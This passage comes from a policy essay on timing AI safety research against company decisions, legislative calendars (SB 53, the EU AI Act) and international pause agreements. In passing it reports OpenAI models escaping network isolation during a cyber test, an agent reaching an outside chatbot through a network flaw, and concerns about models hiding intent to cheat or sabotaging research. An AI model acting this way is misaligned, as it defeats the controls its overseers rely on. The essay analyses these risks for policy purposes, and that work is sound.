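(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) MacAskill and Taylor score the 2027 world lower than the 2035 one mainly because they think a sudden leap in AI makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also score the 2045 world lower, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, above all China's, to have more influence by then. On these figures, people should concentrate on the 2027 world only if they can reduce the risk of takeover there by about 30 to 50 per cent more than in the 2035 world. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition, but funders probably don't, because large sums are hard to spend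 well in a short time.

This can change whether the quick study or the better one comes out ahead. The calculation here assumes that Levin's leverage figures measure only how far someone can reduce the risk of takeover, and that the estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 apply to decisions before 2029, in 2029–2036 and after 2036. With Taylor's estimates included, leverage before 2029 falls from 3 to about 2.3 times that of the middle years, and the quick study still leads by 5.4 to 5.3. With MacAskill's, it falls to about 1.9 times, and the better study leads by 5.7 to 5.5. Neither author would put much weight on such margins, since they describe several of their probabilities as guesses and say that on a different day they might have ranked the 2027 world first.

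Some research, such as work on preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup, aims to make the future better if humanity avoids an AI takeover. The gain is $p\times\Delta v$, where $p$ is the chance of avoiding takeover and $\Delta v$ is how much the work improves the future if that happens. MacAskill and Taylor expect $p$ to be higher on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and AI will probably improve less abruptly. They are unsure whether $\Delta v$ rises or falls. It could fall because safety researchers have close ties to today's leading companies and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese firms take the lead. MacAskill and Taylor tentatively advise people doing this work to plan for worlds like the 2045 one.

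That advice may not suit every such problem. Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States, if the country dominates AI, at about 22 per cent in the 2027 world and 7 per cent in the 2045 one. Research on preventing coups could therefore be most useful in the 2027 world, even though there would be the least time to do it.

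## Which decisions at AI companies cannot be reopened?

A period such as 2029–2032 is too broad for a researcher who wants to influence a particular decision at an AI company. She needs to know who makes the decision, by when, what result would change it, and how hard it would be to reverse.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the final decision to accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. So even if a finding convinces the advisory group, it may not change the safeguards.

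### Publishing a model or hosting it

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A company that publishes them can take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have made. Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. If someone later discovers that Ergo can help with a dangerous task, Amazon can warn people and build its next model differently, but anyone who has already downloaded Ergo can keep using it.

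A decision to publish a model's weights should depend on findings about what other people could turn the model into, because anyone with the weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Testing the model with its safeguards in place may show that it is safe to host but reveal little about whether it is safe to publish.

A release can be irreversible and still matter little. The Rundown AI reports that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are also public, was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. If published models can already do the same harm, holding Ergo back would prevent little of it, and a report on that harm would be of little use to Amazon even the day before release. The decision to publish weights matters most for the first company to do so at a new level of capability.

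A company that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it later, though doing so would lose sales and disrupt customers. It can also host the model for some months before publishing the weights. Postponing that irrevocable step has quasi-option value, but a hosted trial could still miss dangers that appear only once outsiders can retrain the model.

A company that receives a late finding about a hosted model can restrict access instead of withdrawing the model completely. OpenAI, for example, offers strong cybersecurity and biology capabilities only to people it has vetted, through services called Daybreak and Rosalind. A company gives up less by restricting access than by withdrawing a model from everyone, so it is more likely to act on late evidence if it has that option. Even complete withdrawal does not undo every effect of release, since a rival may already have trained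 its own model on the withdrawn model's answers.

### Using a model before its release

Companies use new models themselves before they sell them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In internal deployment, employees use the model for their real work, outside the isolated environment where it was trained. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a major change in risk.

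Before OpenAI allows a model to be used inside the company, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. Research on how models act inside a company has to arrive before this review. The review comes before the public launch, and outsiders may not hear about it. OpenAI can cut off the model's access at any time, but that won't bring back any confidential data the model has already sent to an outsider, and engineers may have to search for faults in any code it has written.

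Some of the danger comes before any release decision. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models evaded the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A study timed for a release decision would not have helped, because the decision that mattered was how to isolate the models before the test.

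### Training methods and a model's character

Heads of research choose how to train a model, and it is easiest to change that choice before a large training run begins. They would want to know, for example, if a training method teaches models to hide what they are doing. OpenAI checks during training how easy a model is to monitor, and a model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. If a study showed before the run that a method suppresses such admissions, the company could pick another method. After the run, it would have to repeat some or all of the training.

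A company can divide this choice into smaller ones. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.) OpenAI was using smaller runs to see how the model behaved before committing to the large one. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to document the safety of every such frontier run before continuing it. Under that rule, a finding that arrived after one run had begun could still affect the next run, or even a later stage of the same one.

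A company can easily rewrite its description of a model's intended character, such as how the model should weigh honesty against obedience. Changing an existing model takes further training, which may not alter its behaviour in every situation. Change can also become harder from one generation to the next. If a company uses one model to write or grade the training material for its successor, the successor may inherit unwanted traits. Customers also build products around the behaviour they are used to. The dominance of a single AI design could make a change of method even harder.

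### Handing research to AI systems

A company can hand its research to AI without formally deciding to, because managers assign one task at a time and each assignment looks easy to reverse. This delegation may extend to security. OpenAI said in August that it expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitoring system already runs detectors on every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

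OpenAI has set as many as 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and its training runs involve large numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one. People could not read that much output, so a company that stopped trusting its AI monitors would have to cut back the research those monitors cover, unless it had others to replace them.

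Evidence that AI researchers sabotage their work, or make errors that reviewers miss, should lead a company to return some of the work to humans. But this becomes harder as human researchers leave or lose practice, and as code that only AI has reviewed accumulates. This resembles the earlier example in which the cost of withdrawing a model doubled every quarter, so nothing marked the last moment when a report could be useful. Once an AI has helped design its successor, the company would have to examine the successor too, and the systems it no longer trusts may be its best tools for doing so.

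### How long testers get

OpenAI has described how long it allowed for testing GPT-4o, a model it released in 2024. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model for several months before release. These versions came from different stages of training, so a fault found in an early version might have disappeared by the launch, and new faults might have appeared. Testers must have had less time with the final version than those several months.

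OpenAI's response to its Astra model in 2026 shows how quickly a company can act on a test. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework. OpenAI would slow the model's development and expand testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

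The confirmation took twenty-five days, but OpenAI had already tightened security based on the preliminary result. By contrast, the chemical regulator would restrict a substance only when she was 95 per cent confident that it was too dangerous. Where a company acts on a danger it can't rule out, a quick and imprecise test can be very valuable, because it only has to raise a serious doubt about safety. A slower test can then be valuable for removing that doubt or showing which safeguards would be enough.

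In both cases, the time available for testing was weeks or months, though two cases from one company can't show whether that time is growing or shrinking. A two-year study has to begin before the model in question exists, so it can help only if it examines weaknesses that future models will share with present ones.

Competition can shorten the time further. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A result that would have held a model back before a rival's launch might not hold it back afterward.

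In the two-period release example, a company that can't take its model back does better to wait for the report, because waiting is worth 4.8 and releasing immediately is worth 2. If rivals win customers while the company waits, a safe model earns only a fraction $r$ of the 6 it would otherwise have earned in the second period. Waiting is then worth $4.8r$, which is less than 2 when $r$ is below about 0.42. The company then releases without the report, even though the model is as dangerous and the report as accurate as before.

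### Deadlines that companies have moved

OpenAI has nevertheless postponed its work several times. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It restarted the jobs one by one as it secured them. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

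The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training used a flaw in the network's address system to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within fifteen minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within thirty minutes. If this alert was of that kind, they far exceeded the limit. The company now has a central control that stops a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That will help only if the September delay came from carrying out the order rather than deciding to give it.

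OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it expects to have to "hit pause" again. Pauses this short do little for slow research. In the earlier example with a yearly hazard of 0.25, an eleven-day pause adds less than 1 per cent to the value of a three-year study. It can make much more difference to a security test that takes a week.

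A pause also puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals carry on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, used this as an argument for shared rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

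Under such a rule, a company could pass a limit only once the evidence had arrived, not on a set date, so slow research would delay the decision instead of coming too late to affect it. Companies would then have a strong reason to accept weaker evidence, so much would depend on who judged it. Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company that waits will still lose customers to its rivals unless they keep to the limit too, as in the example with $r$.

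Agreement may be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted in October that OpenAI would soon find out how difficult it is to slow AI development at all, let alone to get every leading developer to slow down together. OpenAI has promised to work on industry standards with or without government support. It may not get that support in the United States, since President Trump told reporters in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

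The proposed measure is also in dispute. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would set the first limit according to whether people can still monitor what models do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If he is right, a model could become much more dangerous without reaching the limit, and the evidence required at that point would come too late.

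### Computing contracts and the division of computing power

AI companies commit to paying for computing power years before they use it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the company's revenue has been growing fast. Evidence that the company should develop AI more slowly for several years could change the amount if it reached executives and directors before they signed the contracts. If it arrived later, the company would have to pay for capacity it didn't need or find someone to take it over.

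The company can change how it uses the chips much more easily than it can change the contract. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. A study of how to divide the pool can therefore be useful long after the contract is signed. The contract may still make it harder to give customers a smaller share, because a company with large bills needs the revenue.

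Gan models that division for a single company over a hypothetical eighteen months, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, half the computing power goes to research on stronger models, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Total computing power doubles every six months. As in Gan's earlier model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

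Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge $S$, which reduces the risk of catastrophe per month to

$$\lambda=(\text{risk from using models}+\text{risk from training stronger ones})\times e^{-S}.$$

Knowledge grows by $0.086\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}\right)$ a month, where $s$ is the share of computing power that safety research receives. At the starting share of 5 per cent, half of this growth would happen without any dedicated computing power, for example through studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

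In the model, safety work is best done early. If the company raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent for six months, the extra knowledge cuts every later monthly risk by about 17 per cent under Gan's formula. An increase in the first six months gives the full reduction for the remaining twelve, including the most dangerous ones. If the company waits until the last six, it is still building up that knowledge during the most dangerous months and gets the full reduction only at the end. Customers also lose least when computing power is taken from them early, because models are weaker then and each unit is worth less to them.

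Taking the extra computing power from customers and concentrating it near the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance at full speed is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value they would have received over the eighteen months. Gan finds that also slowing research on stronger models would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point in the 75 per cent case, for the same loss to customers.

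These figures follow from one scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk. In the basic version, the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, and safety knowledge never goes out of date, so the case for early work is strongest for findings that will last.

The company can also take computing power from the research on stronger models, which delays them by less than one might expect. In the model, the pace of research rises with the square root of the computing power it receives, so halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71 per cent of what it would have been. Because computing power keeps growing, the slowed company then makes up some of the lost ground. If it would have reached a given capability in month $t_0$ at full speed, it now reaches it in month

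$$t=12\log_2\!\left(1+\sqrt2\,\bigl(2^{t_0/12}-1\bigr)\right).$$

| Month at full speed | Month with half the research share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.0 | 2.0 months |
| 12 | 15.3 | 3.3 months |
| 18 | 22.1 | 4.1 months |

Without growth in computing power, the last delay would be 7.5 months. Smaller changes have little effect on the dates. If the safety share starts at 14.8 per cent, each percentage point moved out of capability research delays the end of the period by about three days.

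So even a drastic shift of computing power gives slow research only a few more months. A pause of 4.1 months would raise the value of the three-year study in the earlier example from 4.7 to 5.1. The same shift could help safety researchers inside the company much more, because they would have the extra computing power as well as the time.

### Fixing who controls the company

When a company goes public, it settles who will make many of its later decisions. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes Anthropic's filing of 26 October. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They can give away most of their wealth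 without losing that vote, but their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for ninety days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

The founders and the board can revise a plan for an AI company's governance structure fairly easily until the company sells shares to the public. A finding about which arrangements keep a company to its safety commitments under commercial pressure would be most useful before then. Afterwards, changing the structure requires the consent of people who hold power under it. The founders and trustees might be able to agree on a change, but public shareholders could hardly force one, so how reversible the structure is depends on whom a researcher can persuade.

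A mistake here could also reduce the value of later research on other subjects. The chance that a company acts on bad news, written $q$ in the release example, depends on who has the power to act and what they stand to lose. If the controlling group stopped listening to safety researchers, accurate and timely reports on every later model would lose much of their value. Concentrated control could equally raise $q$, since founders who can't lose a shareholder vote are freer to accept the losses from a pause.

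The table marks a decision as recurring if the company can make it again with modest effort or expense, though any harm done in the meantime may be permanent.

| Decision | Who decides | Deadline | Result that could change it | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's weights | Executives | Publication | Outsiders could retrain the model to do new kinds of harm | Irreversible |
| Host a model for customers | Executives, with advice from safety staff | Launch, then any later day | Safeguards fail in tests or in use | Recurring; withdrawal costs sales |
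| Use a new model internally | Executives, with advice from safety staff | Before the model leaves isolation | The model evades controls | Recurring; leaked data cannot be recovered |
| Choose training methods and character | Heads of research | Start of each large run | A method teaches models to hide their behaviour | Costly to reverse; requires retraining |
| Hand research to AI | Managers, task by task | No fixed date | AI sabotages work or makes errors that reviewers miss | Costly to reverse, and more so over time |
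| Sign a long computing contract | Executives and board | Signature | The company should slow down for years | Costly to reverse; payments continue |
| Divide computing power | Executives | Any month, but early safety work protects for longer | Some safety work is unusually productive | Recurring |
| Pause or pass a capability limit | Executives, or several companies by agreement | Each new level of capability | Safeguards are inadequate | A pause is recurring; passing a limit may be irreversible |
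| Fix control of the company | Founders and board | Sale of shares to the public | A structure fails to protect safety commitments | Costly to reverse; needs the consent of those in control |

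## When do legislative calendars shut research out?

OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model as soon as a preliminary test looked bad. A legislature can rarely move that fast, because it has to follow its calendar and its members need a reason to spend part of a crowded session on AI. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues get this attention from the US federal government. He described three mostly independent processes: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians are willing to do. When all three coincide, a policy window opens, a limited period in which a legislature or agency is ready to act on an issue. The window closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem or lose interest in it.

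Kingdon found that specialists tend to develop proposals for years before anyone in power wants them. When a policy window opens, there is little time to devise a new proposal, so advocates present one they already have as the answer to a current problem. A researcher who starts a two-year study when the window opens will probably miss it. She has to begin earlier, without knowing when or whether the window will open.

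Some windows for influencing policy close on fixed dates, such as the end of a session, the last day of a consultation or an agency's statutory deadline. The constant hazard used earlier describes these badly, because a study keeps its full value until that date. Other windows open without notice after an election or an accident. Researchers can't time a study for those, but they can have one ready, so how long its findings stay current matters more.

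### A veto and a second bill

California's attempts to regulate frontier models show how much a few months can matter. In 2024 its Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

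Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

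By then it was too late to supply the missing analysis. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input "when there was time to make changes to the bill". Researchers in the earlier chemical example knew the regulator's standard of proof and could choose a test that met it, but Wiener and his advisers learned the governor's standard only when he vetoed the bill.

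Newsom then asked three scholars to lead an expert report on frontier AI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The experts release a draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53 |
| 17 June 2025 | The experts release the final report |
| 8 July 2025 | New version of SB 53, based on the report |
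| 5 September 2025 | Last amendments |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53 as the year's session ends |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

Wiener had left room for the report in his bill. The January text, in LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), stated only an intent to legislate on frontier models, possibly using the experts' findings. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Senate passed the bill nearly three weeks before the final report came out. Because of the placeholder, the experts did not have to wait for someone to start a new bill.

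The final report arrived 80 days before the last amendments. If it had taken three months longer, it would have missed the 2025 session. That would probably have meant a year's delay rather than a lost opportunity, because the Legislature works in two-year sessions and 2025 was the first year of one. People had much less time to comment on the final text. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes a vote late on a Friday night, one week after the last amendments. The day before the vote, the Assembly committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

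The delay also improved the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that, since the veto, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and that in May 2025 Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues thought that the evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft. A report in time for SB 1047 could not have included any of this. But the delay also left California without a law of this kind for another year.

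### What the report changed

The report's influence is clearest in the law's wording. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) opens with findings that name the expert group and repeat several of its principles almost word for word. One is that a "robust and transparent evidence environment" can reward companies for good safety practice. Another finding cites the report as evidence of the advances in AI capabilities that made the law necessary.

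The law's requirements are harder to attribute to the report. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal serious dangers and provides for planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 1047 had already contained versions of all four provisions, so Wiener might have included them without the report.

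The timing suggests that the report did matter for the first two. In July the bill's official subject was still "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers", although the new version also covered safety protocols and incident reports. The Assembly committee credited both additions to the experts. The report may also have encouraged the bill's lighter approach, which requires companies to describe their precautions but does not prescribe any.

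Legislators later dropped some of the report's advice. In July the committee added yearly outside audits from 2030, because the experts had recommended independent assessment. By September, according to a second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns. They had also removed the Attorney General's power to update the law's definitions, a power that reflected the experts' advice that thresholds should be easy to change.

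The report may have had its largest effect on Newsom. He had rejected SB 1047 for lack of evidence, and he could now sign SB 53, which cited the evidence he had asked for. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes the report's three leaders as saying that the law moved towards their principle of "trust but verify". But SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and Newsom might have signed a bill that weak without the report. If so, the report's only value was in the changes it made to the bill's text.

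### Waiting for evidence

Newsom's veto was part of a wider dispute about how much evidence a legislature should have before it regulates AI. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, AI may advance too suddenly for them to prevent harm.

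In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn against setting the standard of evidence too high. They argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded, and engineers who looked only at that record would have felt safe. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an explanation. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

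Their most important argument is that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. If companies hold the relevant facts and have no duty to reveal them, a legislature may know little more in two years than it does now. Similarly, holding a model back in the earlier release example did little good if nobody would learn anything in the meantime. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI laws to make it easier to find and study risks, and list fifteen aims for such laws.

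On the other side, they quote the investor Martin Casado, who wants new rules only once people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. They also quote a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who say that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends laws that generate evidence. The report also accepts simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. Both sides can therefore support a disclosure law such as SB 53. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must give legislators a yearly summary of the incidents that companies report, which is the kind of evidence Casper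 and colleagues want. The two sides disagree about more restrictive rules, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

Early mistakes can last, which is one reason to be careful with restrictive rules. Bommasani and colleagues describe the first US cigarette warning, a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous", which Congress required after companies had lobbied against anything stronger. South Dakota had considered a skull and crossbones. Weak federal rules then overrode stronger state efforts, and Bommasani and colleagues think a better warning would have changed smoking habits more.

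But their history of the internet shows that mistakes can also become permanent when nobody regulates. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers were warning about poor computer security by 1976, and in 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. The authorities prosecuted the student but left the underlying weaknesses in place. By the time the internet became commercial, it was too late to rebuild its foundations.

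A legislature that insisted on scientific consensus would wait longest. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposes that a leading AI conference organise the search for consensus, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel aims to report every five years and has produced six reports in 37 years. If a similar five-year process for AI began in January 2027, its first report would come before about 66 per cent of decision importance on Ryan Greenblatt's figures, but only about 38 per cent after Trevor Levin's adjustment for leverage. Bommasani admits that consensus often forms slowly, and concludes that researchers should pursue it more aggressively.

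### Rules that legislators can update

As with any decision, the dilemma is less severe if legislators can easily correct a rule later. SB 53 applies to "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. This definition may already be out of date. In his 4 December reply to OpenAI's proposed limits, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations. If his count includes all the training that counts under the law, those models are exempt from the requirement to publish a safety report with each new frontier model. Anthropic would still be subject to the law if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

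Kaplan's figures came just in time for California's Department of Technology, which has to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, any change has to go through the Legislature, whereas an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General make it directly. Evidence that the threshold is wrong therefore has to arrive in time for the department's review and then for a session of the Legislature.

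Negotiators worked out the European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, during 2023 and settled them that December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, and the duties for these models began a year later. Research on what the duties should be was therefore most useful before the end of 2023, some twenty months before any company had to comply with them.

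If training a general-purpose model took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the EU presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" and imposes extra duties on its developer. The European Commission can change this threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangerous models of this kind. A finding about a single model can therefore be useful at any time.

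Other parts of the Act have scheduled reviews. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on the Act as a whole and propose amendments if necessary. A researcher who thinks the lists leave out a dangerous use of AI has a chance to get it added every year, while one who objects to the Act's basic design may have to wait until 2029.

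### Dates that Europe postponed

The EU has also shown that a fixed date can move. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies need technical standards to know how to comply, and the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025, but the standards were not ready. Legislators then passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to postpone the rules until the standards and the national authorities were in place, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains.

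| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2027 | 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

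The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". Companies had to prepare for a date that legislators were about to change, and researchers who dropped a study because it would miss August 2026 may have been wrong to do so.

The extra sixteen months help some research more than other research. Someone who studies how to test hiring software for bias can still influence the standards if the standards bodies have not finished them. But the new date does not help someone who thinks the law covers the wrong systems, because the list of high-risk uses is already in force and she has to persuade the Commission to change it.

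The Omnibus was the first formal amendment of the Act since its adoption in June 2024, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. Besides postponement, legislators used it to add new bans on sexual images, which *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes. The bans had little to do with the late standards, but they fit Kingdon's account, in which people with a proposal ready can use a policy window that opened for another reason.

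### The next Congress and China's plans

In the United States, the nearest fixed date is 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its supporters have to introduce it again. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, will die unless Congress passes it within a month. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

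The Democrats' victory in the November midterms improved the political conditions for such a bill, but did not create a full policy window. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, and overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. Research that would help draft a narrower ban, such as work on how to tell whether a company is using AI to build its successor, could still be useful immediately, because the bill's sponsors have to settle its definitions before they introduce it.

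Congress could also pre-empt, or override, state laws such as SB 53. A bill to do this would face the same January deadline. It could, for example, make SB 53 the national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no good way of staying up to date. This matters less in California, which passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and can replace a bad definition in the next session. Congress passes far fewer laws. If it adopted the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and barred states from setting their own, evidence against that threshold might have no chance to change the law for years, as happened with evidence against the first cigarette warning.

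China may offer an earlier opportunity. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Faster legislation gives research less time to influence the first drafts. China's legislature normally publishes draft laws for at least thirty days of public comment, which is enough time to submit a finished study but too short to carry out a new one.

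### The last useful review of an international pause

Governments may one day agree to pause frontier AI development and to review the agreement at set dates. No such agreement exists, but Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how late a review could come and still keep one going. In the model, two countries, one about six months ahead of the other, stop developing stronger AI for 36 months, but their computing power keeps growing. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the faster it can therefore catch up. It would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in.

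This catch-up time is also the time that the leading country has to detect the cheating and respond. Suppose each country gets a payoff of $C$ if both keep to the pause, $R$ if both race, and $T$ if it cheats without an answer from the other. Monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of $m$ times a month, so cheating stays hidden for $w$ months with probability $e^{-mw}$. A country will keep to the pause if

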